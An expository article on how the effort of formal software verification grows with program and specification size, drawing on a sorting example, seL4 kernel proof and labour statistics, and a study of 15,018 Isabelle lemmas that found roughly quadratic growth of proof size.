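# How the effort of formal verification grows with specification and system size

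## Specifications, proofs and what it means for effort to scale

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proof to establish that a program does what it should. Testing runs a program on some inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them. Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, show the practical difference. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, reports that the testing tool Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. It found none in the verified parts of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness.

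Such proofs take a lot of work. Only 13% of the roughly 35,000 lines in CompCert's original development were the compiler itself; the rest were specification and proof. The seL4 operating-system kernel has roughly twenty times as much proof as code. If the amount of proof grows in proportion to program size, large systems can be verified given enough resources, but if it grows faster, verifying them may remain impractical. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who spent twelve years on formal methods before turning to testing, distinguishes four obstacles that are all called "scale": the length of proofs, the limits of automatic algorithms, the tooling that real programming languages need, and the supply of skilled people. How effort grows with size is mostly a question of proof length.

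### A sorting function and its specification

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do. Gernot Heiser, one of the researchers behind seL4, explains the idea in a blog post, *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), with a function that takes a list of integers and returns it in increasing order. That English description is too loose to prove anything about. Heiser breaks it into five conditions on the result:

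1. It is a list of integers.
2. It has the same length as the input.
3. No element is smaller than the one before it.
4. Every element occurs in the input.
5. Every integer occurs exactly as often as it does in the input.

The program below, known as insertion sort, meets all five. The notation `a :: l` means the list that starts with `a` and continues with `l`.

```
insert a []       = [a]
insert a (b :: l) = if a ≤ b then a :: b :: l else b :: insert a l
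sort []           = []
sort (a :: l)     = insert a (sort l)
```

Each row of the table adds a condition. The middle column gives a wrong answer to `sort [3, 1, 2]` that still satisfies all the conditions so far, and the last column gives the new fact about `insert` that a proof needs.

| Conditions | Wrong answer still allowed | New fact to prove about `insert` |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | [3, 1, 2] | It makes the list longer by one |
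| 1–3 | [0, 1, 2] | It turns a sorted list into a sorted list |
| 1–4 | [1, 1, 1] | Its result contains only `a` and the old elements |
| 1–5 | none | It raises the count of `a` by one and changes no other count |

The program is the same four lines in every row, while the specification and the proof get longer. In the post, Heiser mistakenly states that conditions 1–4 suffice when the input numbers are all different, but [1, 1, 1] satisfies all four because condition 3 allows equal neighbours. No proof tool would have caught this mistake because, as Donaldson points out, a checker rejects a faulty proof but cannot detect an error in the specification, whether a person or an AI writes the proof.

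The facts in the last column are lemmas, intermediate statements proved on the way to a larger theorem. For example, one lemma states that inserting an element into a sorted list leaves the list sorted. The empty list is sorted, and `sort` inserts the head of a list into its sorted tail, so by induction `sort` returns a sorted list for input of any length. Sortedness can also be an invariant, a property that every operation of a system must preserve. A program that keeps a list sorted while users insert, delete and merge entries needs one lemma per operation, showing that the operation preserves sortedness.

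*Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the textbook Software Foundations, requires the result to be sorted and to be a *permutation* of the input, which covers conditions 2, 4 and 5. Proving these two properties for two functions, `insert` and `sort`, takes four main lemmas. Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, a doctoral thesis that draws on the seL4 proofs, describes large verifications in the same way, with n properties over k lines of code taking about n × k lines of proof. With a fixed list of properties, the proof grows in proportion to the code, but if larger programs also need more properties, it grows roughly as the square of the code size.

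Heiser treats it as obvious that condition 5 takes much more proof than condition 4, and offers no measurement. Worked examples only partly support this. In a quicksort example in *Debugging Program Verification Proof Scripts (Tool Paper)* (2018), proving the permutation property requires help from the user. Filliâtre, in *Insertion sort (arrays)*, calls insertion sort harder to verify than some faster algorithms because it shifts elements along the array. Midway through a shift, the array is not a permutation of the input, so the user has to describe what it would be with the missing number back in place. However, Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, an earlier edition of the textbook chapter, gives the sortedness lemma for `insert` four stars for difficulty and the permutation theorem for `sort` three. Which condition is harder to prove seems to depend on the algorithm and the tool.

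Authors often prove only part of the full specification. *A Verified Timsort C Implementation in Isabelle/HOL* (2018) has 1,600 lines of proof for 500 lines of C. Most of the proof is about the stack that the algorithm uses for bookkeeping, and the paper leaves full functional correctness for later. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015), which looked at sorting routines that students had verified, lists full proofs and proofs of sortedness alone in separate columns. This is why Heiser calls the proof-to-code ratio, lines of proof divided by lines of verified program, a meaningless metric. Timsort's ratio of about three would presumably be higher if the full specification were proved, even with the same C code.

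### Writing the proof

A proof script is the text from which a computer checks a proof. In a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL4 or Lean, the author writes the script step by step, with steps such as using induction, splitting into cases or applying a lemma. A small program at the core of the assistant checks the resulting proof. The argument can be as intricate as the problem demands, but the author has to supply it and, according to Donaldson, never knows how close they are to finishing.

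A solver-based verifier such as Dafny, F* or Verus requires less work from the user, who annotates the program with what each function may assume and must guarantee, and adds an invariant for each loop. The tool turns these annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. For a simple sorting routine, the user may never see a proof. But because solvers rely on heuristics, renaming a variable or reordering two assertions can break a proof that worked before, with little indication of what to fix. Donaldson cites reports of this from Amazon Web Services, which has used Dafny heavily.

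The two kinds of tool overlap, because proof assistants can call automatic provers too. Ringer and colleagues report that Sledgehammer, which connects Isabelle to such provers, could prove about 60% of the theorems in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle developments.

Large verifications usually also involve refinement, a proof that a more detailed description of a system does only what a more abstract one allows. Conditions 1–5 determine the output but not the method, so insertion sort on lists refines them, and a C program that sorts an array in place can refine the list version. Many properties proved of the abstract description then also hold for the detailed one. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) reports that seL4's security properties were much easier and faster to prove on its abstract specification than on the code. One of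 the 29 people interviewed for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) described adding intermediate layers mainly when the team was nervous about how hard it would be to match the code to the specification.

### What gets measured

Researchers who study verification effort usually measure code, specifications and proofs in lines, though lines are a poor unit for all three. They usually measure human effort in person-weeks or person-years.

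For code, Matichuk imagines a program of 100,000 very complicated lines whose entry point returns immediately without calling any of them. The program looks difficult but is trivial to verify. Sorting is a more realistic example, since many algorithms that differ greatly in code length meet Heiser's five conditions.

Lines are an even cruder measure of specifications. "Permutation" is one word, but it relies on a definition elsewhere. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and a proof took more than 350 years. People also use "specification" for different things. The Timsort paper's 400 lines of "specification" set out the algorithm step by step in a modelling language, so they are closer to a program than to conditions 1–5. An alternative is to count what users asked for, which Klein and colleagues did for seL4 using function points, an international standard for sizing software by its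 requirements. Function points are more principled than lines, but in this case their correlation with the length of the C code was only about 0.2, against about 0.9 for lines of abstract specification.

Proof size is hard to measure because it depends on which lemmas are counted as part of a theorem's proof. Matichuk gives a toy example of a three-line proof that uses an eleven-line lemma. Its size could be 3 or 14, and Matichuk counts 14 but excludes lemmas from earlier libraries. Automation distorts the count further, since one command can replace a page of steps. In a solver-based verifier, the solver's reasoning does not appear in the source. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) found that contracts and helper proofs together were of the same order of size as the implementation and its tests, but this comparison excludes the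 solver's reasoning.

*Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) found a strong linear relationship between person-weeks of work and lines of proof script, both for projects and for individuals. There is no reason to expect the same relationship when an AI agent writes the script, since it can produce thousands of lines while its user does something else.

### Linear and quadratic growth

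Effort grows linearly with size if doubling the size doubles the effort, and quadratically if it quadruples the effort. The table starts from a hypothetical program of 10,000 lines that takes 10 person-years to verify.

| Lines of code | Person-years, linear | Person-years, quadratic | Per 1,000 lines, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
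| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |

Under linear growth, every entry in the last column would be 1. Heiser's second objection to proof-to-code ratios is that comparing them makes sense only if the two quantities are linearly related. Under quadratic growth, a team that verifies a larger system will have a worse ratio than a team that verifies a small one, even if both teams are equally good.

Real effort would also include a fixed part and a part proportional to size, something like a + bn + cn² for a system of size n. The squared term exceeds the proportional one only when n is greater than b/c. Below that size the data can look nearly linear, so measurements from a few small programs are a poor basis for predicting the effort at a million lines.

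### Three questions about growth

"Does effort grow quadratically?" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

Scaling can mean that, within one finished project, lemmas with larger statements have disproportionately larger proofs. This can be tested by measuring every lemma in the project, as Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) did in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*. They found a quadratic relationship between statement size and proof size. Such comparisons have thousands of data points and keep the tool and the project constant. But each point is a lemma, not a system, and Klein and colleagues note that the coefficients varied widely between projects, so a curve fitted to one project doesn't predict the effort needed for the next.

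Scaling can also mean that larger projects have disproportionately larger proofs than smaller ones. The evidence here consists of totals for whole systems, such as Heiser's table of six systems, three verified in proof assistants and three with solvers. Besides code size, the six differ in their verification tools, of which there are four, and in the length of their specifications, which run from about 600 to 4,900 lines. Heiser draws quadratic curves through the points but explicitly declines to call them good predictors.

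Scaling can also mean that the effort of verifying one system rises faster than its size as developers add to it. This is what anyone planning a large verified system most wants to know, but it has the least evidence. The ideal evidence would be a record of the same system at successive sizes, with the same theorem proved each time and the labour logged for every addition. seL4 has a long history, but much of the growth in its proofs came from new theorems and new hardware, not from a bigger kernel. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012), which reports on work with the PikeOS kernel, holds that specifying and verifying a real system takes more effort than the sum of its components. That is a judgement from experience, with no estimate of how much more.

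Researchers have tried to link the first question to the third by combining results. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) found that lines of specification correlate with lines of code in seL4. If proof size grows with the square of specification size, and effort grows linearly with proof size, then effort should grow with the square of code size. Klein and colleagues, who combined these results, also point out a weakness in the argument. The 2013 study counted lines of specification for each kernel call, while the lemma study counted the definitions behind each statement, and nobody has shown that the two measures correlate.

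Matichuk gives a reason to believe the conclusion anyway, at least for microkernels. Every feature must preserve every invariant, and each feature relies on and modifies data structures that other features use, so adding a feature creates new proof obligations for the existing ones. If this causes the quadratic growth, a system whose parts share little state may avoid it.

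## The seL4 kernel: code, specification, proof and labour

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can damage anything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps this part small by moving device drivers and most other services into ordinary programs. seL4 is a microkernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. It provides threads, separate address spaces, message passing between programs, and capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that entitle a program to use a particular object. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented in *seL4* what they believed to be the first machine-checked proof that a complete general-purpose kernel meets its specification. Much of the data on how verification effort grows comes from this kernel.

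### Three descriptions of one kernel

The proof connects three descriptions of seL4. The abstract specification describes what each kernel call does, and the executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. The team wrote the executable specification as a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. The third description is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand from the prototype.

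The scheduler, which chooses the next thread to run, shows how the two specifications and the C code differ. In the abstract specification, it may pick any runnable thread or an idle one. In the executable specification, it searches the queues from the highest priority down and takes the first runnable thread. The C code does the same search with pointers, arrays and structs. The queues repeat information in the thread states, so the proof must also show that the two always agree.

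Two refinement proofs link the three levels, both using forward simulation. For each proof, the team defines a relation between the states of the detailed version and the states of the abstract one. It then shows that for every step the detailed version can take from a related state, the abstract version has a matching step that leaves the two states related again. Combining the two proofs gives the main theorem, that the C code refines the abstract specification.

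| Description | Lines in Isabelle | Invariants | Lines of proof linking it to the row above | Person-years for that proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | about 75 | – | – |
| Executable specification | 13,000 | about 80 | 110,000 | 8 |
| C code | 15,000 | 0 | 55,000 | just under 3 |

In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct. It also left 1,200 lines of boot code out of the proof. That leaves 7,500 lines of verified C, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel.

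### Why invariants took most of the work

The first refinement proof is twice as long as the second and took almost three times the labour. About 80% of that labour went into proving invariants, and the rest into showing that the two specifications correspond.

Invariants take a lot of work to prove because each one concerns the whole kernel. For example, if the scheduler keeps its queues as doubly linked lists, one invariant might be that every back link points to the right entry. The team has to prove that every function in the kernel preserves this, not just the scheduler's own, because any function that writes through a pointer could corrupt the list. How hard this is depends on how the code uses the data. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes strong interdependence as a drawback of making a kernel so small.

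The central invariant of seL4 is that every reference in the kernel points to an object of the expected type. It is easy to state and, for most of the code, easy to prove. The trouble comes from two operations, deleting an object and reusing its memory for an object of another type. Before reusing a region of memory, the kernel performs one cheap test: does the capability for that region have any descendants in the tree that records which capability came from which? If it has none, the region is safe to reuse. The argument for this needs several more invariants:

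1. Every object that refers to other objects has a capability pointing to it somewhere.
2. Any capability to an object inside the region descends from the region's own capability.
3. If one object refers to another, there is a way back from the second to the first.

If there are no descendants, the first two invariants imply that no object in the region still refers to anything, and the third implies that nothing outside the region refers to an object in it. But the team then had to prove that every kernel operation, including deletion, also preserves these three invariants. In this way, one short invariant led to many of the more than 150 that the team eventually proved.

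The designers knew that invariants would take a lot of work to prove, and they tried to limit that work. For example, seL4 checks for interrupts only at a few chosen points. If an interrupt could arrive anywhere, its handler might run while a list was half updated and its invariant temporarily false. A team at UCLA that tried to verify a Unix kernel in the 1970s had already concluded that invariants dominated the effort.

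### Lines and person-years in 2009

The two refinement proofs contain 165,000 lines, all written by hand. The often-quoted figure of 200,000 also includes the verification framework, libraries and tool-generated proofs. Trustworthy Systems describes all 200,000 lines as manually written, which conflicts with the 2009 paper. The ratio of proof to code ranges from 19 to 27, depending on which proof total and which count of C code are used.

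The correctness proof took about 20 person-years, of which about 9 went into reusable tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. Heiser complains in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* that other authors keep getting this wrong. The distinction matters a lot for estimating how effort grows, because a kernel twice the size would not need a second set of libraries. Designing and programming the kernel took another 2.2 person-years, so the kernel-specific proof took five times as much labour as the kernel. The team estimated that it could verify a similar new kernel in 6 person-years.

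Some of the labour does not appear in the finished proof. In *Secure Microkernels, State Monads and Scalable Refinement*, Cock, Klein and Sewell describe several occasions when the team hoped a simple version of an invariant would be enough, wrote several thousand lines of proof, and then reached an operation that required the complicated version. The first refinement also led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes related to bugs, and the team made the rest to simplify the proof.

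### Growth after 2009

By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. In 2017 Klein and colleagues put the proofs at over 600,000 lines, although the kernel had barely grown and still had only about 10,000 lines of C. That is around 60 lines of proof per line of C, compared with 23 using the 200,000-line total for 2009. The comparison is rough because the later count includes proofs about software that runs on top of the kernel.

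Some theorems that the team added after 2009 required little effort. Integrity, the property that a program cannot change data without permission, took 7.4 person-months to prove on the abstract specification. The team estimated that proving it directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

Proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, because refinement does not automatically preserve it. For example, if the abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread, a kernel that picks a thread based on a secret meets the specification but leaks the secret. The team therefore had to remove such free choices from the abstract specification and repair the existing proofs. This took 18.5 person-months, compared with the 4 originally spent writing that specification.

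A proof of this size also becomes hard to navigate. In *Proof Engineering*, a 2015 conference talk, Klein, Matichuk and colleagues counted 22,000 stated lemmas in 500 files. They rated learning Isabelle as easy, learning about microkernels as not too bad, and finding one's way around the proof as hard.

### Specification size and code size

*Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing* (Staples, Kolanski and colleagues, 2013) examined whether larger pieces of code have proportionally larger specifications, comparing the sizes for each function that seL4 offers to programs. A function such as "delete this capability" calls many internal functions, so the researchers first extracted a slice for each offered function, containing only what lies on its call path. They did this for the abstract specification, the executable specification and the C code, and counted lines in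 a normalised layout.

| Sizes compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Executable specification and C code | 0.95 |
| Abstract specification and C code | 0.92 |
| Abstract and executable specification | 0.89 |
| Function points and abstract specification | 0.31 |
| Function points and C code | 0.19 |
| Function points and executable specification | 0.15 |

The top three correlations probably overstate the relationship somewhat. Slices overlap, so a long internal function that many calls share adds its length to each of them. seL4 has one such function, a complicated recursive deletion, and the calls that use it are among the longest at every level. The C code should also be expected to match the executable specification, because programmers wrote one from the other. Even the abstract specification describes the effect of each call step by step, so it grows with the code in a way that a short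 property like "the output is sorted" would not.

Recursive deletion also helps explain why function points did so badly. They largely don't measure how complicated an algorithm is, so the calls that use deletion got low scores despite their length. Even without the shared deletion code and one outlier, the correlation was only 0.37. The counts may also have been imperfect, because seL4 has no requirements document, so the researchers worked from the user manual, and none of them had counted COSMIC function points (the variant they used) before. Earlier studies of other software had also found that these function points predict code length poorly.

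For seL4, measuring growth against code gives much the same result as measuring it against this kind of specification. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this might look worrying, since a large program ends up with a large specification, which people may misread. Their answer is to prove short properties of the specification, as the team did with integrity and confidentiality.

### Proof size and effort

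Staples and colleagues then studied how labour relates to proof length. They used repository logs, meeting notes and progress reports to reconstruct the effort for nine projects around seL4, three of which are specifications. capDL, which appears in three rows, is a language for describing which program holds which capabilities.

| Project | Thousand lines | Person-weeks | Person-weeks per thousand lines |
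|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement, executable to abstract | 96.6 | 368 | 3.8 |
| Refinement, C to executable | 53.3 | 138 | 2.6 |
| Confidentiality | 27.1 | 75.9 | 2.8 |
| Refinement, abstract to capDL | 20.4 | 66 | 3.2 |
| Integrity | 7.1 | 28.5 | 4.0 |
| Executable specification | 6.0 | 92 | 15.3 |
| Abstract specification | 4.9 | 15.3 | 3.1 |
| capDL specification | 2.1 | 27.5 | 12.9 |
| capDL policy proof | 0.9 | 11.3 | 13.3 |

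The straight line that fits these points best is

effort in person-weeks = 9.98 + 3.35 × thousands of lines.

A project takes about ten weeks to start, plus one week for every 300 lines. The fitted line accounts for 91% of the variation in effort (R² = 0.914). The fit was similarly good for 24 contributions by individual engineers (R² = 0.93). Its slope is not comparable with the slope for projects, because the researchers measured the size of each contribution as the sum of all changes the person made, including lines that someone later rewrote.

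The fit has only nine points, and the largest strongly affects it. Without that point, the same table gives an R² of about 0.73 and a slope of 2.1 person-weeks per thousand lines. The point is also one of the least precise, because its 368 person-weeks are a rough estimate of 8 person-years converted into weeks. The executable specification is far above the line because its effort includes two person-years spent programming the Haskell prototype.

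Staples and colleagues also tested whether schedule pressure, difficulty, team size or an engineer's years of experience affected productivity. None had a statistically significant effect, although with so little data only a large effect would have shown up. On this evidence, proof length is a reasonable proxy for labour within one team using one tool. So if effort grows faster than the kernel, the main reason must be that the proof does too, since each line of proof takes about the same effort.

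### What changes cost, and the quadratic conjecture

Whenever developers change a verified kernel, someone has to repair the proof. The 2009 paper gives several examples, and the 2014 paper adds the first one below. The team did not have enough data for a general estimate in either paper.

| Change | Size of the change | Cost of re-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about a day's work | 2–3 days |
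| New call that combines a fixed sequence of existing calls | a day's work | under a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell code modified, 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years, 32% of the effort up to then |
| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year, 17% of the original proof effort |

A reply capability lets a program that has received a message answer the sender once. The kernel creates it when the message arrives and deletes it right after use. Before the team added reply capabilities, seL4 created and deleted capabilities only under carefully restricted conditions, and many invariants relied on this. The team had to prove those conditions on many new paths through the code. Some did not hold there, so the team had to either write special-case proofs or change the invariants and prove them again for the entire kernel.

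While the verification was still under way, Cock and colleagues proposed a general rule for the effort of verifying a new feature. The effort is proportional to the feature's size if the feature has its own data structures that nothing else uses, but to the feature's size times the kernel's size if it is entangled with the rest of the kernel. Adding an entangled feature of size s to a kernel of size n then takes about k × s × n effort for some constant k, and building a kernel from nothing to size n out of such features takes about kn²/2. They therefore conjectured that the effort on seL4 up to that point had been quadratic in the size of the kernel. They had no measurements to support this, and the study of individual lemmas by Matichuk and colleagues came years later.

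The conjecture of quadratic growth applies to invariants, while Cock and colleagues expected the refinement proof itself to grow linearly. Of the 11 person-years for seL4, invariants in the first refinement took about 6.4 and everything else about 4.6. If the conjecture holds, a kernel twice as large and equally entangled would take 4 × 6.4 + 2 × 4.6, or about 35 person-years. Purely linear growth would give 22 person-years and purely quadratic growth 44.

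The effort spent on changing the kernel allows a crude check of how effort grows with code size. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces made the Haskell code 37% larger. Effort would have risen by 37% if growth were linear and by 88% if it were quadratic (1.37² = 1.88). It rose by 32%, even though the team also had to deal with modifications to existing code. This looks linear, but the comparison favours the later work, because by then the team had its methods in place and knew the kernel well, whereas the earlier effort included learning both. The mechanism behind the conjecture was certainly present, since the new features brought many new invariants that the whole kernel had to preserve.

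Reply capabilities increased the code by 5%. Quadratic growth predicts about 10% more effort for that increase, but the team needed 17%. This small change took more effort than predicted and a large one took less, which suggests that the number of existing invariants a change disturbs matters more than its size.

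## The study of 15,018 lemmas that found quadratic growth

Cock and colleagues conjectured that the effort spent on seL4 was quadratic in the size of the kernel, but one finished kernel is only one data point. Matichuk and colleagues got many more by measuring lemmas. A large verification contains thousands of them, from minor facts about lists to the final theorem, and a program can count the size of each statement and proof. They measured 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof in total, and found that proof size rises roughly with the square of statement size. Chapter 4 of Matichuk's thesis gives a fuller account, including the fitted equations.

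The lemmas come from six Isabelle developments. Four are parts of the seL4 verification:

- AInvs proves the invariants of the abstract specification.
- Refine proves that the executable specification refines the abstract one.
- Access proves integrity.
- InfoFlow proves confidentiality.

The other two were the largest software verifications in the Archive of Formal Proofs. JinjaThreads formalises a Java-like language with threads and proves, among other things, that a compiler for it is correct. SATSolverVerification proves that several SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true, are correct. None of the six developments is about C code, because the sample leaves out the proof that links seL4's C code to the executable specification. That proof was a third of the original handwritten proof.

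### Measuring proofs and statements

The size of a lemma's proof is the number of lines used to state and prove the lemma and every other lemma it depends on, directly or indirectly. Each lemma counts once, however often the proof uses it. Definitions and lemmas from other developments don't count. Facts that Isabelle proves automatically, such as the termination of a simple recursive function, count as zero because nobody had to write a proof.

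The study measures the raw size of a statement by counting the distinct constants needed to write it, including all those its definitions depend on. A constant in Isabelle is anything with a name and a fixed meaning, such as a kernel function, a data structure, an invariant or the logical operator "and".

Matichuk explains the counting with a small example. Suppose an earlier development has defined two complicated propositions, A with a size of 100 and B with a size of 200, and that they have no constants in common. A new development then defines C and E:

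```
C = (not A) or (not B)
E = B xor C              (exactly one of B and C is true)
```

It proves two lemmas about them:

1. If E, then A or not B.
2. If E and B, then A.

Both lemmas are easy to check by hand. If B is true, then C amounts to "not A". Since E allows only one of B and C to be true, C must be false, so A is true. If B is false, lemma 1 holds because of its "not B", and there is nothing to prove for lemma 2.

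The raw sizes are:

| Item | What counts | Raw size |
|---|---|---|
| C | C itself, A (100), B (200), "not", "or" | 303 |
| E | E itself, "xor", everything in C | 305 |
| Lemma 1 | everything in E, "if–then" | 306 |
| Lemma 2 | everything in E, "if–then", "and" | 307 |

B adds nothing to E because C already includes it. (The thesis gives 306 for lemma 2 as well, but that count leaves out "and".) Lemma 2 is the earlier example of a three-line proof with a size of 14, because it uses the 11-line proof of lemma 1. Counting only the 3 lines would make lemma 2 look far easier than lemma 1, even though most of the work had already been done in proving lemma 1.

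Raw size can be badly misleading when a statement mentions something it doesn't need. For example, "C or not C" is true whatever C means, but its raw size is 303 because the count includes A and B, which C depends on. (The thesis gives 305 because it counts "or" and "not" twice.) Replacing C with a variable leaves only "or" and "not", so the size drops to 2. The idealised size of a statement is the raw size it would have in its most general form.

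No algorithm can compute this exactly for every statement, since that would require knowing precisely why each one is true. Matichuk approximates it from the finished proof by dropping every constant whose definition the proof never uses. The thesis doesn't do this for lemma 1, but the result is easy to work out. The proof uses the definitions of C and E but not those of A or B, so A, B and the constants counted only because of them drop out, 300 in total. That leaves C, E, "not", "or", "xor" and "if–then", so the size falls from 306 to 6.

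Here are the sizes for the final theorem of each development:

| Development | Lemmas measured | Raw size | Idealised size | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AInvs | 2,790 | 1,292 | 949 | 32,214 |
| Refine | 4,143 | 2,398 | 1,746 | 67,856 |
| Access | 724 | 1,395 | 1,083 | 8,116 |
| InfoFlow | 1,665 | 2,029 | 1,323 | 19,579 |
| JinjaThreads | 5,215 | 579 | 453 | 39,821 |
| SATSolverVerification | 481 | 99 | 57 | 21,788 |

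The last column adds up to about 189,000 lines, and the thesis doesn't explain how this relates to the total of 215,000.

For the four seL4 developments, statement size includes definitions from the whole seL4 verification, whereas proof size includes only lines from the development in question. The lemmas that Access uses from AInvs therefore don't count toward its proof size. This is probably a large part of why the proof of its final theorem is only a quarter as long as that of AInvs, even though its statement is slightly larger. Matichuk counts the outside definitions because proofs about the abstract specification tend to follow its structure, so the specification's size affects the work even when somebody else wrote it.

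### The fitted curves

For each development, Matichuk fitted the curve y = ax² + bx + c, where x is the size of a statement and y is the number of lines in its proof. R² is the share of the variation in proof size that the curve accounts for.

| Development | R², raw | R², idealised | Curve for raw size | Curve for idealised size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AInvs | 0.845 | 0.937 | 0.0258x² − 8.18x + 395 | 0.0433x² − 4.40x + 100 |
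| Refine | 0.724 | 0.799 | 0.0120x² − 5.36x + 519 | 0.0174x² + 2.37x + ? |
| Access | 0.735 | 0.889 | 0.0032x² − 1.11x + 86.5 | 0.00604x² − 0.915x + 57.4 |
| InfoFlow | 0.154 | 0.730 | −0.000374x² + 1.74x + ? | 0.00789x² − 3.65x + 260 |
| JinjaThreads | 0.457 | 0.694 | 0.0563x² − 16.5x + 473 | 0.117x² − 16.0x + 281 |
| SATSolverVerification | 0.798 | 0.802 | 1.71x² − 65.4x + 376 | 4.12x² − 77.5x + 224 |

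The question marks stand for two entries printed as "<2.2e-16", which look like p-values in the wrong column. The calculations below set both to zero and use the thesis's unrounded values for the other coefficients.

Quadratic growth means that each additional constant adds more lines of proof than the one before. On the idealised curve for AInvs, one more constant adds about 37 lines when the statement has 475 constants, and about 78 when it has 949, the size of the final theorem.

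The raw measure fails most obviously on InfoFlow. The coefficient of x² is negative, so the curve eventually bends downwards, and it predicts about 2,000 lines for a final theorem whose proof has almost 20,000. Matichuk traced this to a cluster of lemmas with a raw size of around 2,000 and very short proofs. These lemmas state general facts but mention the entire abstract specification, one of the largest constants in the development, much as "C or not C" mentions C but is true whatever C is. Proof engineers write such "over-specified" lemmas because Isabelle's automation handles concrete terms more easily, and because it isn't worth generalising a lemma that will be used only once. With idealised sizes, the cluster no longer distorts the fit, and R² rises from 0.154 to 0.73.

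AInvs has a milder version of the same problem. The abstract specification leaves some operations nondeterministic, but it also contains optional deterministic versions of them. No proof in AInvs uses the deterministic versions, yet they count towards the size of every statement that mentions the specification. Matichuk did not investigate the outliers in JinjaThreads and SATSolverVerification, because the team didn't know those proofs well enough.

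### Is it really a square?

Matichuk also tried linear, exponential and cubic curves. The linear and exponential curves had "extremely low" R² values. The cubic curve fitted marginally better than the quadratic, but its x³ coefficient was tiny. Matichuk concluded that the relationship is quadratic.

This is less decisive than it sounds, because the thesis doesn't give R² for any of these alternatives. A straight line often fits curved data quite well. For points exactly on y = x², with x spread evenly from zero upwards, the best straight line has an R² of 0.94. Real statement sizes aren't spread evenly, so the linear fits could be much worse, but without their R² values we can't tell how much the squared term improves the fit.

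Adding a cubic term barely improved R², which is a better argument against cubic growth than the term's tiny coefficient. The coefficient's size isn't evidence, because at a statement size of 1,000, even a coefficient of 0.00001 contributes 10,000 lines.

A more direct test would be to fit y = axᵏ and estimate the exponent k from the data, but Matichuk reports no such fit. The quadratic fits can't rule out an exponent of 1.6 or 2.4, and either would greatly change an extrapolation to a larger system.

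### Properties multiplied by code

Matichuk explains the quadratic growth by the n × k pattern from the sorting example, with n properties to check over k lines of code. Suppose a kernel has 100 functions and 50 invariants. Showing that every function preserves every invariant takes 5,000 small proofs. If both numbers double, to 200 functions and 100 invariants, it takes 20,000.

The same reasoning can be applied to a single lemma. Say that p of the constants in its statement describe properties and q describe code, so the statement has size x = p + q, and that every combination of a property and a piece of code takes a fixed amount of proof. Then:

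- If p is always the same fraction s of x, the proof is proportional to pq = s(1 − s)x², which is quadratic.
- If p stays the same while the code grows, the proof is proportional to p(x − p), which is linear.

So the explanation predicts quadratic growth only if larger statements involve more properties as well as more code. This is plausible for an invariant proof about a kernel, since new features tend to bring new invariants. The natural way to test the explanation would be to count p and q separately for these lemmas, but nobody has done so.

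The results give it some support. AInvs consists of invariant proofs, and Access proves integrity, which also takes the form of an invariant. These two have the best idealised fits, at 0.937 and 0.889. InfoFlow proves confidentiality, which requires comparing several executions of the kernel, and it fits less well. But the pattern is based on only six numbers, and the same team wrote four of the developments.

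The coefficients also depend on how good the automation is. In later chapters of the thesis, Matichuk builds Eisbach, a language for writing automated proof procedures in Isabelle, and uses it to shorten several existing proofs from Refine considerably without changing the statements they prove. If automation reduces the number of lines needed for each combination of property and code, proofs become shorter, but their length still grows quadratically.

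### How well the curves predict proof size

A curve with a high R² can still give a poor prediction for the most important proof, that of the final theorem. The predictions below come from putting the idealised size of each final theorem into the curve fitted to its own development.

| Development | Lines predicted | Actual lines | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AInvs | 34,900 | 32,214 | +8% |
| Refine | 57,100 | 67,856 | −16% |
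| Access | 6,100 | 8,116 | −24% |
| InfoFlow | 9,200 | 19,579 | −53% |
| JinjaThreads | 16,900 | 39,821 | −57% |
| SATSolverVerification | 9,200 | 21,788 | −58% |

Five of the six predictions are too low, three of them by more than half. Some underestimation is expected, because each final theorem depends on more lemmas than anything else in its development, so its proof should be long for the size of its statement. But the final theorem is the one a project manager has to budget for. The test conditions were also favorable, since each curve was fitted to data from the same development.

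Predictions from one development to another are much less accurate. The team wrote AInvs to support the three later developments, but its curve predicts 124,000 lines for the final theorem of Refine, 46,000 for that of Access and 70,000 for that of InfoFlow. These predictions are too high by factors of 1.8, 5.7 and 3.6, even though all four developments concern the same kernel.

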